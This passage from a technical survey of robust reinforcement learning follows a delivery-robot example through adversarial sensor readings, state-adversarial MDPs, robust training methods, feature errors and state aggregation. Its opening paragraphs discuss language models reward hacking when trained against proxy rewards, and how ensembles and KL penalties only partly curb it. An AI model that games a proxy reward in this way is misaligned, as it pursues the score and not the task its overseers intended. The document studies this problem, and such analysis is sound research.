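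None of these rules helps if all the models make the same mistake, since three scores of 9 for a false but confident reply look like certainty. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that good ensembles reduce reward hacking, but not eliminate it when their members share errors. It also shows that, for the best policy under a KL penalty of strength $\lambda$, the gain in proxy reward (the reward used for training) is exactly $\lambda$ times the Jeffreys divergence from the base model (the sum of the KL divergences in both directions). At a fixed penalty strength, a higher proxy reward therefore means that the model has moved further from the behaviour on which the proxy was reliable.

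In the language-model test in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, an ensemble improved the true return only slightly over the reference policy and had a lower worst-case return than the correlation-based method. The two methods can be combined by using the ensemble's score as the proxy.

### Timid policies and further questions

A common objection to planning for the worst reward, raised by Regan and Boutilier, is that it makes policies too conservative. Suppose one reply is worth 3 for certain and another is worth anything from 2 to 10. The worst-case criterion picks the first, giving up as much as 7 points to avoid losing 1. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* addresses this by minimising regret instead, which favours the second reply in this example.

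Training with a penalty for leaving the base policy can also miss much of the possible improvement. In experiments by Laidlaw et al., the $\chi^2$ penalty achieved about 85% of the improvement available from training on the true reward in the traffic and glucose tasks, but only 11% in the pandemic task. The pandemic proxy left out political costs, and staying close to the base policy couldn't make up for the missing information.

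More feedback can supply what is missing. One question settled how the delivery robot should drive. Regan and Boutilier found optimal policies while most of the uncertainty remained. After the first few questions, their regret-based method achieved better worst-case returns than the method designed to maximise them, because its questions were about the rewards that mattered. For problems of this size, with a designer who can answer reliably, the objection is weak.

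Assumptions about the reward can also narrow the set, but relying on them is riskier. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* tested a version that treats the reward as a weighted sum of known features. This version did best when the worst-case reward used those features, but did less well when the reward depended on others. The weights can also become meaningless if the state representation changes.

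Learning a reward by asking people questions is harder for language models, because nobody can list all possible replies in advance. Training also changes which replies the model gives, so people have to keep rating new ones, especially those the reward model scores highly and the base model would rarely write.

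## Guarding against errors in what the agent observes

Even with the right rewards and transition probabilities, the delivery robot may act badly because it misreads its own situation. Suppose a faulty sensor may report either "running" or "stuck", whatever the truth. The usual policy drives fast when the sensor reports "running" and slowly when it reports "stuck". If the sensor reports "running" whenever the robot is stuck, the robot spins its wheels forever. In the worst case, the policy's value falls from 50 to 42.9 when running and from 25 to 0 when stuck. A robot that always drives slowly ignores the sensor, so its values stay at 45 and 22.5.

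### The state-adversarial MDP

In 2020, Zhang and colleagues modelled observation errors with the state-adversarial MDP (SA-MDP), which gives every state $s$ a set $B(s)$ of permitted readings. At each step, an adversary who knows the true state picks a reading $\hat s$ from $B(s)$, and the agent draws its action from $\pi(\cdot\mid\hat s)$. The reward and the next state depend on that action and on the true state $s$. Usually $B(s)$ contains all states within some distance $\epsilon$ of $s$, where $\epsilon$ might be the error of a GPS receiver. The adversary may represent a real attacker or the worst possible noise.

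Finding the worst adversary for a fixed policy is an ordinary MDP seen from the other side. The adversary's actions are the readings it can show, and its reward is the agent's with the sign reversed. Some stationary deterministic adversary is therefore the worst from every state, and the policy's worst-case values are the fixed point of

$$(\mathcal{L}V)(s)=\min_{\hat s\in B(s)}\sum_a\pi(a\mid\hat s)\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')\Big].$$

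Zhang and colleagues prove that this operator is a contraction. Under the delivery robot's usual policy, the stuck state is worth 0 because the adversary shows "running" there. In the running state, a reading of "running" gives a value of $12+0.8\times 0.9\times 42.9=42.9$, and a reading of "stuck" gives $9+0.8\times 42.9=43.3$. The worst adversary chooses the lower value, so it reports the truth while the robot is running and misleads it only when it is stuck.

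### Why no fixed set of transition models will do

The adversary can influence the action only through the policy. In state $s$, the next-state distributions it can bring about are

$$\Big\{\sum_a\pi(a\mid\hat s)\,P(\cdot\mid s,a)\;:\;\hat s\in B(s)\Big\}.$$

This set depends on how the policy responds to readings that belong to other states. The set contains one distribution per state if the robot always drives slowly, and two if it follows the usual policy. In a robust MDP, by contrast, the set of models is fixed before the agent chooses a policy.

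The delivery robot shows that no fixed set of transition models, rectangular or not, can give every policy the right worst-case value. The usual policy has a worst-case value of 0 when the robot is stuck and 42.9 when it is running. A model can give this policy a value of 0 when stuck only if driving slowly never frees the robot. The always-slow policy also drives slowly when stuck, so the same model would make it worth 0 too, but its actual worst-case value there is 22.5.

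The dependence on the policy also explains why improving a policy one state at a time fails. If the agent changes its response to the reading "running", the adversary can trigger the new response in every state where it may show that reading.

### Why there may be no best policy

An appendix to the 2020 paper illustrates the consequences with three states in a ring. The agent can stay where it is or move on, from $S_1$ to $S_2$ to $S_3$ and back to $S_1$. It earns 1 for leaving $S_1$ and 1 for each step it stays in $S_2$ or $S_3$, and nothing otherwise. The discount factor is 0.99, and the adversary may show any state as any other. These are the worst-case values of several policies:

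| Policy | From $S_1$ | From $S_2$ | From $S_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move in $S_1$, stay in $S_2$ and $S_3$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move | 33.67 | 33.00 | 33.33 |
| Toss a coin | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The first policy is optimal without an adversary and earns 100 from every state. With an adversary, it earns nothing, because the adversary shows the agent $S_2$ when it is in $S_1$ and $S_1$ when it is anywhere else, so the agent always takes the wrong action. The same attack works against any deterministic policy whose action depends on the observed state. The only other deterministic policies are always staying and always moving, and neither matches the coin toss from all three states, so deterministic policies can be inferior to randomised ones.

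No randomised policy is best from every state either. The adversary can show any reading in $S_2$, so the agent earns 100 from there only if it stays on every reading. It then earns nothing from $S_1$, where the coin toss earns 50. Staying with probability 0.9 improves on the coin toss from all three states, with values of about 60.7, 65.9 and 63.4, but still earns less than 100 from $S_2$.

The same conflict arises for the delivery robot. A stationary policy with the highest guaranteed value from the running state drives fast about 43% of the time, whatever the reading. It is worth 46.4 from the running state but only 16.8 from the stuck state. Always driving slowly is best from the stuck state, so the designer has to specify where the robot starts.

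Zhang and colleagues left open whether a policy with memory could avoid this. Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues (2026), in *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs*, use the same three-state example to prove that it cannot in general. To be sure of earning 100 from $S_2$, an agent must stay after every possible sequence of readings, but the adversary can show it the same sequence in $S_1$. For any given starting distribution, however, a best policy with memory exists.

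The argument assumes that the agent does not see its rewards. In $S_1$, an agent that stays and sees a reward of 0 could work out where it is. A real delivery robot could tell from its lack of progress that it is stuck. Such information is worth using before turning to worst-case methods.

### A loose bound and the penalty it inspired

When no policy is best everywhere, one can at least ask how much a given policy may lose. The 2020 paper bounds the loss in terms of the total variation distance $D_{\mathrm{TV}}$, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event:

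$$\max_s\big\{V_\pi(s)-\tilde V_\pi(s)\big\}\le\alpha\,\max_s\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}D_{\mathrm{TV}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s),\pi(\cdot\mid\hat s)\big),\qquad \alpha=2\Big[1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big]\max|r|.$$

Here $V_\pi$ is the policy's ordinary value and $\tilde V_\pi$ is its value under the worst adversary. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, the discount factor is 0.99, and misreadings change the action probabilities by at most 0.01 in total variation. Then $\alpha$ is 19,802 and the upper bound on the loss is 198. But values lie between 0 and 100, so the loss can never exceed 100 anyway. The bound is informative only when the total variation distance is below about 0.005.

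A more direct argument gives a tighter bound. We can pair a run with correct readings and a run with false ones so that they choose the same action with probability at least 0.99 at each step. The runs are identical until their actions first differ, and from then on the loss is at most 1 per step, so the expected discounted loss is at most 50.3. The loss reaches this maximum if a misreading adds a 1% chance per step of an action that ends all future reward, which reduces a policy's value from 100 to 49.7. A small total variation between action probabilities can therefore allow a large loss, because total variation doesn't account for how much harm each action does.

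The bound is still useful as a guide to training. Its right-hand side is zero for a policy that responds identically to all permitted readings of each state, and this suggests penalising differences in the response. For a policy whose actions are Gaussian with mean $\mu(s)$ and covariance $\Sigma$, Zhang and colleagues add the regulariser

$$\frac12\sum_s\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\big(\mu(\hat s)-\mu(s)\big)^{\!\top}\Sigma^{-1}\big(\mu(\hat s)-\mu(s)\big),$$

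where the sum runs over states visited in training. Each term is the largest Kullback–Leibler divergence between the responses to the true state and to a permitted reading, and this divergence in turn limits the total variation distance. One way to find the maximum is gradient ascent with added noise, since the gradient is exactly zero at the true state. Another is to compute an upper bound on how far the network's output can move. For Q-learning, the penalty instead applies when some permitted reading makes another action look better than the current favourite.

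In simulation, the penalty worked far better than the bound would suggest. On Humanoid, a walking robot with 376 state variables, ordinary PPO had an average return of 5,271 without an attack and 884 under the strongest of five attacks. With the penalty, it averaged 6,624 without an attack and 6,074 under the strongest. On Hopper, the penalty raised the attacked return from 733 to 1,403. Simply training on attacked readings did badly. On Hopper, a policy attacked in half its training steps averaged only 174, even when tested without an attack. In the Atari game Pong, attacks that could change each pixel by one brightness level out of 255 reduced an ordinary agent's score from 21, the maximum, to −21, the minimum. The penalised agent still scored 21 under attack, and the output bounds proved that no permitted attack could have changed any of its actions.

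*A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) places penalties of this kind in the same framework as trust-region methods, which limit how much each update can change the policy.

Adding noise to observations offers a way to certify a minimum return, which Zhang and colleagues considered out of reach for most tasks. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each observation before the policy acts, and derives lower bounds on a risk-sensitive return when all the perturbations in an episode share one budget $\epsilon$. With an $L_2$ budget, the perturbations change the distribution of whole episodes by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of at most $\epsilon^2/(2\sigma^2)$, and so by a total variation distance of at most $\epsilon/(2\sigma)$.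 If $\epsilon$ is a tenth of $\sigma$ and returns lie between 0 and 100, the perturbations therefore lower the noisy policy's expected return by at most 5. The noisy policy may itself be worse than the original, and an adversary with a fresh budget at every step could do more damage.

### Training against a learned adversary

A trained agent's neural network may respond erratically to tiny changes in its input, and the smoothness penalty addresses this weakness. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) point out in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* that a policy can be fragile even without a neural network. They computed the exact optimal policy for a small grid with traps. An adversary that misreported the agent's position by one cell could make an agent following this policy walk into a trap repeatedly.

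Finding the worst adversary means solving an MDP, so a standard algorithm can learn that adversary. Alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA) trains the adversary against a fixed agent, then the agent against a fixed adversary. Training the agent is harder. A fixed adversary produces readings with fixed probabilities in each true state, so the agent faces a partially observable MDP and can benefit from memory. In the grid, a policy with eight memory states earned almost the full reward against the adversary that had defeated the optimal policy, though a new adversary could adapt to it. In the simulated robot experiments, the agent used an LSTM, a neural network with memory.

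Each cell in the table gives the average return without an attack, followed by the lowest average under six kinds of attack.

| Robot | PPO | Smoothness penalty | ATLA with memory | ATLA with memory and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,167 / 636 | 3,705 / 1,076 | 3,487 / 1,224 | 3,291 / 1,772 |
| Walker2d | 4,472 / 1,086 | 4,487 / 2,908 | 3,920 / 3,219 | 3,842 / 3,239 |
| Ant | 5,687 / −872 | 4,292 / 2,511 | 5,612 / 716 | 5,359 / 3,765 |
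| HalfCheetah | 7,117 / −660 | 3,632 / 3,028 | 5,766 / 2,485 | 6,157 / 4,806 |

The combination did best under attack on all four robots, which supports the view that there are two separate weaknesses. On Ant, which has 111 state variables, the learned adversary helped little without the penalty. On Hopper, a stronger penalty could not replace the adversary, since the return without an attack fell to 1,436 at the largest weight tested. Memory alone didn't help much either, as PPO with an LSTM but no adversary scored −513 under attack on Ant and −886 on HalfCheetah.

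### Keeping track of the possible states

A policy can also use memory explicitly, by keeping a list of the states it might be in. Sun and Zheng's belief-enriched pessimistic Q-learning does this. After each reading $\hat s$, the agent removes from its list $M$ every state that could not have produced that reading. It then chooses the action

$$\arg\max_a\ \min_{m\in M\cap B(\hat s)}Q(m,a)$$

and replaces each remaining state with the states that could follow it. If the permitted errors and the possible transitions are right, the true state is always on the list.

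The delivery robot shows both the benefit and the drawback. Suppose it knows that it starts out running. Under the nominal action values, driving fast is worth 50 and driving slowly 49, so it drives fast. It may then be running or stuck. In the worst case, driving fast is now worth 20 and driving slowly 25, so it drives slowly. Its readings give no information about its state, so both states stay on the list and it drives slowly forever. This plan guarantees 46.2, more than the 45 from driving slowly throughout. But after ten slow steps the chance that the robot is still stuck is only about 0.6%, and it keeps driving slowly because the list doesn't include probabilities.

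Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, examined where the protection comes from. The original method uses worst-case reasoning both in the targets for learning $Q$ and in the choice of actions after training. They trained a variant, PB-GT, that collects data in the same way but learns from ordinary targets, and then tested each method's learned values with both worst-case and ordinary action selection. They used a five-by-five grid where each step gives a reward of −1, reaching the gold gives +10 and hitting the bomb gives −10. The attacker could report a neighbouring cell instead of the agent's true one, and episodes lasted at most 1,000 steps. For each of 500 training runs, they recorded the lowest return over 21 learned attackers and the case of no attack.

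| Learned values | Rule after training | Average without attack | Average lowest return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | Greedy | 7 | −969 |
| Pessimistic | Worst-case | −687 | −744 |
| Pessimistic | Greedy | −15 | −976 |
| PB-GT | Greedy | 7 | −950 |
| PB-GT | Worst-case | −732 | −848 |

Applying the worst-case rule after training provided most of the protection. With pessimistic values, this rule beat the greedy rule on 90% of runs. Pessimistic targets added a smaller gain on this grid and no measurable gain on a continuous version.

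On this grid, however, the full method ran into the 1,000-step limit in about 70% of episodes even without an attacker, because its list still held between three and four cells on average and one of them was often next to the bomb. In 268 of the 500 runs, it did worst with no attacker. An error of one cell was large for such a small map. On the continuous version, where errors were smaller, the method averaged 3.7 without an attack, compared with 4.1 for ordinary Q-learning. Under an attack designed for each agent, the method averaged 2.0 and Q-learning averaged −20.8. Venkatesh and colleagues suggest using the worst-case rule only when the list is long or the leading actions are close in value.

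### Robust partially observable MDPs

Probabilities are useful again if a sensor's errors have stable frequencies. A robust partially observable MDP allows the probabilities of readings or transitions to lie anywhere in a set. Zhang and colleagues describe the SA-MDP as a kind of robust partially observable MDP with uncertainty about how readings arise. They contrast it with earlier robust versions, such as Osogami's (2015), which take the worst case over transitions.

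An adversary that can distort readings differently at every step is too strong a model of a miscalibrated sensor. *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (2026) studies an adversary that must choose one set of probabilities for the sensor's readings and keep it. Given a finished policy and a maximum acceptable loss, the paper looks for the largest change in those probabilities that keeps the loss within the limit.

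For the delivery robot's usual policy, we can do this by hand. Suppose the designer accepts any value of at least 45 from the running state, which is what driving slowly would guarantee. The usual policy meets this standard as long as the sensor is wrong no more than 80% of the time in each state. The designer could check this by comparing the sensor with an accurate reference a few dozen times. The SA-MDP allows an error every time, so a designer who relied on it would give up the fast policy to guard against an extreme case.

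When the adversary can adapt and both sides have memory, the problem becomes a game. Kaplowitz and colleagues split each step into two half-steps, each with a discount factor of $\sqrt\gamma$. The adversary picks a reading in the first, and the agent acts in the second. Only one side sees the true state in the resulting game, and a solver for such games already existed. It keeps an upper and a lower bound on the value and stops when they are close enough.

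Memory can help either the agent or the adversary. In a two-step game, the value was 0.25 when neither player had memory and 0 when both did, because an adversary with memory could tailor its false readings to the agent's first action. In a 12-step version of the Atari game Freeway, the adversary could make the agent confuse two starting positions. The agent's value was 0.857 without an adversary. With one, it was 0.759 when neither player had memory and 0.817 when both did. Exact solutions are limited to short problems. On random test games, two extra steps multiplied the solving time by roughly 20 to 30, and a ten-step game with 3.1 million states took 37 minutes.

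### When nearby readings call for the same action

All the conflicts so far arise because a false reading calls for a different action from the true one. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error*, argue that this is rare. They assume that every permitted reading has the same best action as the true state:

$$\arg\max_a Q^*(\hat s,a)=\arg\max_a Q^*(s,a)\qquad\text{for all } s \text{ and all } \hat s\in B(s),$$

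where $Q^*$ gives the action values of the best ordinary policy. That policy then chooses a best action whatever the adversary shows, so it loses nothing. No policy under attack can do better than the best policy without one, so it is also the best robust policy, from every state. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, turn the assumption into a restriction on the adversary, who may show only readings that preserve the best action.

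The assumption suits attacks on images. Changing each pixel of Pong by one brightness level doesn't move the ball, so the best action stays the same and any loss is due to the network. The assumption fails for the delivery robot and the three-state ring, where the adversary can make the agent mistake one state for another that calls for a different action. It also fails for a car whose GPS error is large enough to hide which side of a wall it is on.

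Li and colleagues prove that exceptions occur only within $\epsilon$ of a tie between best actions or of certain jumps in $Q^*$. They say that ties are almost absent from most complex tasks, and estimate the volume of the exceptional set at around $\epsilon^d$, where $d$ is the number of state variables. This is too optimistic, because if $Q^*$ is continuous and the best action differs between two parts of a connected state space, ties must occur along a whole boundary between them. The states within $\epsilon$ of a boundary take up a volume proportional to $\epsilon$, not $\epsilon^d$, and this volume can grow with the number of variables. Suppose a state consists of 100 independent numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the best action depends on whether their sum exceeds 50. If each number may be off by 0.01, the adversary can flip the best action in about 27% of states.

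A better defence of their conclusion is that choosing the wrong action loses little when the actions have nearly equal values. If each action's value changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, acting on a reading that is off by up to $\epsilon$ loses at most $2L\epsilon$ per step, and at most $2L\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$ in total. With $L=10$, $\epsilon=0.01$ and a discount factor of $\gamma=0.99$, the best ordinary policy loses at most 20. This bound does not hold where values jump, as at the edge of a ledge.

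Trained agents are fragile even though the best ordinary policy is robust in many tasks. Li and colleagues attribute this to standard training, which makes the average error in the action values small, while robustness depends on the largest error. For example, if states lie on a line from 0 to 1, a network might be wrong only in 50 evenly spaced intervals, each one millionth wide. These intervals cover just 0.005% of states, yet an adversary that can shift readings by up to 0.01 can move any reading into one of them. Their algorithm, CAR-DQN, therefore minimises an approximation of the largest error. On four Atari games, its scores with and without attacks were almost the same throughout training.

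### What robust training costs in practice

Even when one policy is best both with and without an adversary, training may not find it. In a December 2025 study, Li and colleagues compared standard policy training with training against the strongest adversary on four simulated robots. The last two columns give the lowest average return under six attacks.

| Robot | Standard, no attack | Robust, no attack | Standard, attacked | Robust, attacked |
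|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 | 2,101 | 79 | 1,001 |
| Walker2d | 4,662 | 2,095 | 336 | 1,270 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 | 1,412 | −213 | 1,079 |
| Ant | 5,381 | 1,709 | −3,107 | 1,648 |

Robust training reduced the ordinary return by 32% to 72%. The study attributes this loss to the search for a policy, not to a conflict between robustness and ordinary return. Gradient methods stop wherever small changes no longer help, and the strongest adversary creates many such points at policies that are robust but poor. The robot experiments can't confirm this explanation on their own, because nobody knows whether nearby readings have the same best action in these tasks. But the study also constructs a small problem in which they do, and robust training can still stop at a policy that achieves less than half of the standard policy's improvement over the worst possible return.

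The proposed remedy, BARPO, adjusts the adversary's strength during training to help the agent get past the poor stopping points, and the study reports that it consistently outperforms plain robust training. The loss in ordinary return also depends on the method. The 2021 combination of a learned adversary, memory and the smoothness penalty lost 6% of PPO's ordinary return on Ant, 13% on HalfCheetah and 14% on Walker2d.

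## Guarding against errors in the state representation

A wrong state representation produces the same error every time, so extra readings don't help as they would with a noisy sensor. Suppose the delivery robot's map has a single state, "corridor", for both dry and wet floors. Every reading on either floor returns that label, so even if the robot knows its position exactly, its policy can't treat wet and dry stretches differently.

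Starre, Loog and Oliehoek (2022), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with State Abstraction*, describe this as a special kind of partially observable MDP. The agent sees $\phi(s)$ instead of the true state $s$, and $\phi$ is a fixed function, so all the uncertainty comes from different states sharing a label. An agent with memory can recover part of what is hidden. For example, a robot that has just skidded could infer that the floor is wet, if wet floors stay wet for a while. But methods for observation errors start from a list of the true states, which a designer who never thought about wet floors doesn't have.

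### One wrong feature changes rewards and transitions together

Many algorithms describe each state-action pair by a short vector of features. In a low-rank MDP, the same $d$ features determine both the transition probabilities and the rewards:

$$P(s'\mid s,a)=\langle\phi(s,a),\mu(s')\rangle,\qquad r(s,a)=\langle\phi(s,a),\nu\rangle.$$

The vectors $\mu(s')$ and $\nu$ are called factors. An error $\delta$ in the features changes the reward by $\langle\delta,\nu\rangle$ and the probability of each next state by $\langle\delta,\mu(s')\rangle$.

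In the delivery robot example, the features of a fast trip are the shares of dry and wet floor. A fast trip earns 13 on a dry floor and 8 on a wet one, and the robot gets stuck with probability 0.05 on a dry floor and 0.3 on a wet one. Shares of 0.8 dry and 0.2 wet give the nominal model, with a reward of 12 and a 0.1 chance of getting stuck. If the wet share is really 0.4, the reward falls to 11 and the chance of getting stuck rises to 0.15. Driving fast would be worth 45.8 if only the reward changed and 46.2 if only the chance of getting stuck changed, and both are still better than 45 for driving slowly. Together the changes reduce it to 42.3, so the robot should drive slowly, which a designer would miss by checking the two errors one at a time.

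The problem is easier when the features are known and only the factors are uncertain. Goyal and Grand-Clement (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, write each row of transition probabilities as a mixture of a few distributions, $P_{sa}=\sum_i u^i_{sa}w_i$, where the weights $u$ (the features) are fixed and each distribution $w_i$ (a factor) varies independently in its own set. States share these factors, so their errors are linked and the uncertainty set need not be rectangular by state. Because the weights are never negative, the worst $w_i$ is the one with the lowest expected next-state value, whichever state uses it. The worst cases in different states are therefore compatible, and dynamic programming still works. Some deterministic policy is also optimal.

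The same reasoning applies to uncertain weights, as long as they are nonnegative, sum to one and vary independently between state-action pairs. The adversary picks the worst behaviour for each type of floor, then the worst weights for each state-action pair.

Learned features seldom have such a simple meaning, and some may be negative. *Efficient Duple Perturbation Robustness in Low-rank MDPs* (Hu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) considers errors in general features and factors at once. The obvious uncertainty set, which lets each vector move a limited distance from its nominal value, is non-convex because the probabilities must be nonnegative and sum to one, and they are products of unknown features and unknown factors. With a single feature, for example, a feature of 1 and factors that sum to 1 form a valid model, as do a feature of 0.8 and factors that sum to 1.25. Halfway between them, the feature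 is 0.9 and the factors sum to 1.125, so the probabilities sum to $0.9\times1.125=1.0125$ instead of 1. The adversary would also have to choose a factor vector for every possible next state.

Hu and colleagues therefore look only at how the errors affect a policy's average value. They work with a fixed number of steps $H$ and rewards between 0 and 1. At each step, let $\bar\phi$ be the average feature vector over the pairs that the policy visits in the nominal model, and let $\omega=\nu+\sum_{s'}V(s')\mu(s')$, where $V$ gives the values at the next step. The average action value is $\langle\bar\phi,\omega\rangle$, and the errors change it to

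$$\langle\bar\phi+\eta,\ \omega+\xi\rangle,\qquad \xi=\delta_\nu+\sum_{s'}V(s')\,\delta_\mu(s').$$

Here $\eta$ is the average feature error, and $\delta_\nu$ and $\delta_\mu$ are the errors in the factors. The new uncertainty set limits only the lengths of these "effective" perturbations, $\|\eta\|\le R_\eta$ and $\|\xi\|\le R_\xi$, so the adversary chooses $2d$ numbers per step regardless of the number of states. The problem is still non-convex because it involves the product of $\eta$ and $\xi$, but Hu and colleagues convert it into a semidefinite program, a type of convex problem for which efficient solvers exist.

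This simplification drops the requirement that probabilities be valid. In one of the paper's examples, an agent must guess $m$ bits in a row. If it guesses them all correctly, it earns 1 in every remaining step; otherwise it earns nothing. Suppose the game has 20 steps and five bits, and each transition probability can be off by at most $\delta$. With $\delta=0.01$, the correct policy is worth 15 in the nominal model, 14.26 in the worst valid model and 14.15 under the new criterion. With $\delta=0.2$, it is worth 4.9 in the worst valid model and −2 under the new criterion, even though no reward in the game is negative.

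The radius can also become very large. A simple conversion in the paper sets $R_\xi$ to the reward-factor error plus $\sum_{s'}|V(s')|$ times the error allowed in each $\mu(s')$. With 1,000 next states, each with a value of 10, an error of 0.001 per factor adds 10 to the radius.

Hu and colleagues state that their robust value is never above the standard robust value in any state, but this doesn't hold for pairs that the policy rarely visits. Suppose the policy's last step always uses a pair with features $(1,0)$, and only $\nu$ is uncertain, by up to 0.2. The worst error for the average lowers that pair's reward by 0.2 and leaves the reward of a second pair, with features $(0,1)$, unchanged, even though the second pair's reward could also be 0.2 too high. Their proof takes the worst error separately for each pair, but the method applies one error to all pairs. The claim is safer if limited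 to pairs the policy visits.

Their algorithm, R²PG, evaluates the current policy backwards from the last step and then shifts probability towards actions with higher robust values. With $A$ actions, the expected shortfall from the best policy under the new criterion after $K$ rounds is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2H^4\ln A}{K}}+\sum_{h=1}^{H}\Big(2R_{\xi,h}(1+R_{\eta,h})+6R_{\eta,h}\sqrt d\Big).$$

More rounds shrink the first term but not the second. In a simulation with a few states, Hu and colleagues used $R_\eta=0.01$ and values of $R_\xi$ from 0.05 to 1.2. At the two largest values, 0.8 and 1.2, the second term exceeds 1 per step, the largest reward available. The policies still behaved sensibly. As the radius grew, they moved gradually towards a safe state with a lower reward, and they beat the nominal policy when the test model differed enough from the nominal one. They did not fully reach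 the best worst-case policy because the method optimises an average. The simulation modelled errors as changes in transition probabilities, so it is only a weak test of protection against wrong features.

Even *Robust Successor Features* (2026), which is about representing values through features, defines robustness with respect to uncertainty in the transitions, not in the features.

### When several states share one label

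Merging different states gives them the same description, whereas a small error in a feature still leaves their descriptions different. Suppose a representation merges dry and wet corridors into a single state, "corridor", which is dry with probability $w$ and wet otherwise. Action $a$, driving fast, gives a reward of 1 on a dry floor and 0 on a wet one. Action $b$, driving slowly, gives 0.6 on both. The designer's best estimate of $w$ is 0.8, but it could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.9.

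| Policy | Expected reward at $w=0.8$ | Lowest expected reward in the range |
|---|---|---|
| Always $a$ | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Always $b$ | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| $a$ if dry, $b$ if wet | 0.92 | 0.76 |

The nominal choice is $a$ and the robust choice is $b$. The third policy is better than both, but the agent can't carry it out because it sees only the label. It must choose $a$ with the same probability $p$ on both floors, so it earns $0.6+0.2p$ at $w=0.8$, which is at most 0.8. Changing the uncertainty set can change $p$, but it can't help the agent tell the floors apart.

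*RAAM* (Petrik and Subramanian, 2014) treats the unknown mix of states behind a label as the uncertain quantity. In its robust MDP, the adversary chooses the mix within an $L_1$ distance $\omega$ of nominal weights (this $\omega$ is unrelated to the vector above). At $\omega=0$ the weights are fixed, and at $\omega=2$ any mix is possible. In the corridor example, the robust choice changes from $a$ to $b$ when $\omega$ exceeds 0.4. The uncertainty set is rectangular, which suits the problem because the mix can differ at every visit.

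Fixed weights are risky because the mix of true states within a merged state depends on the policy. Suppose a robot's map merges full and empty parcel shelves with equal weights, and the discount factor is 0.99. Collecting a parcel earns 1 if the shelf is full, and the shelf then stays empty. Cleaning earns 0.1 per step. In the averaged model, collecting earns 0.5 at every step, so it appears to be worth 50, compared with 10 for cleaning. But a robot that always collects actually earns at most 1. If the adversary may choose any mix, the robust policy cleans and earns 10.

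This protection improves the theoretical guarantee. Let $\varepsilon$ be the smallest error with which one number per label can approximate the optimal values. Petrik and Subramanian compare their method at $\omega=2$ with aggregation using fixed weights:

$$\text{robust loss}\le\frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma},\qquad \text{ordinary loss}\le\frac{4\gamma\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

With $\varepsilon=0.1$, $\gamma=0.99$ and rewards between 0 and 1, the bounds are 20 and 3,960, and only the first is below the largest possible loss of 100. Both bounds apply to the loss relative to the best policy that takes the same action in all merged states. Restricting the policy in this way causes a separate loss, which neither method reduces. In the corridor at $w=0.8$, this loss is 0.12, and choosing $b$ instead of $a$ adds 0.20.

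Petrik and Subramanian tested the method on a simulated pendulum that the agent had to keep upright, using a 40 by 40 grid of merged states. Robust and ordinary aggregation both solved the original task easily. They then added a reward for a steep tilt, which only a poor policy could collect. As they increased this reward, robust aggregation gave more stable results than ordinary aggregation. A backup took 8.8 milliseconds with robust aggregation at $\omega=2$ and 8.7 milliseconds with ordinary aggregation.

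Choosing $\omega$ from data is harder. The robust return is a lower bound on the true return if the set contains the mix that each policy produces, but even long logs from the current policy show only the mix under that policy. The paper suggests treating the weights and $\omega$ as regularisation parameters in practice, which loses the guarantee unless $\omega$ happens to be large enough.

Researchers who verify control systems face a similar problem when they divide a continuous space into regions. *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* (2026) points out that the bounds on transition probabilities must cover both statistical error and the variation between all states in a region. More data reduces only the statistical error. Smaller regions usually reduce the variation, but *On the Optimality of Uncertain MDP Abstractions* (2026) constructs a system for which they don't.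 In that system, states from one region can always land in more than one region, and the gap between the upper and lower bounds on the chance of reaching the goal stays above 0.9 however fine the grid is.

The form of the set matters too. *Property-driven Causal Abstractions for Markov Decision Processes* (2026) compares three ways to merge states: averaging them, giving each transition probability an interval, and letting an opponent choose among the merged states, as in RAAM. The interval and opponent methods always produced bounds that contained the true value, and the opponent method usually gave tighter ones. Intervals can combine the worst probabilities of different states into a row of transition probabilities that no actual state has. Averaging took less computation and often led to nearly optimal policies, but it can be arbitrarily wrong.

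### Measuring whether two states are safe to merge

Merging states does no harm if they are equivalent for every action. Starre and colleagues define a bisimulation as a grouping in which any two states in a group have the same rewards and the same probabilities of moving to each group. In an $\varepsilon$-bisimulation, these numbers may differ by up to $\varepsilon$. Each reward and transition probability then lies in an interval no wider than $\varepsilon$, so a designer who can estimate $\varepsilon$ can use a robust MDP. Treating the grouped states as an ordinary MDP may produce a policy that is far from optimal.

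An agent that learns as it acts may not need to know the error in advance. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) bounds the value an agent loses in one episode when it treats each group of states as a single state. It shows that this error causes only an additive loss for algorithms that act on optimistic estimates, even when they don't know its size. This result is useful during learning, but it doesn't guarantee a minimum return.

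A bisimulation metric gives a distance between states instead of a yes-or-no answer. The usual version is the fixed point of

$$d(s,s')=\max_a\Big[(1-\gamma)\,|r(s,a)-r(s',a)|+\gamma\min_{\lambda}\sum_{t,t'}\lambda(t,t')\,d(t,t')\Big].$$

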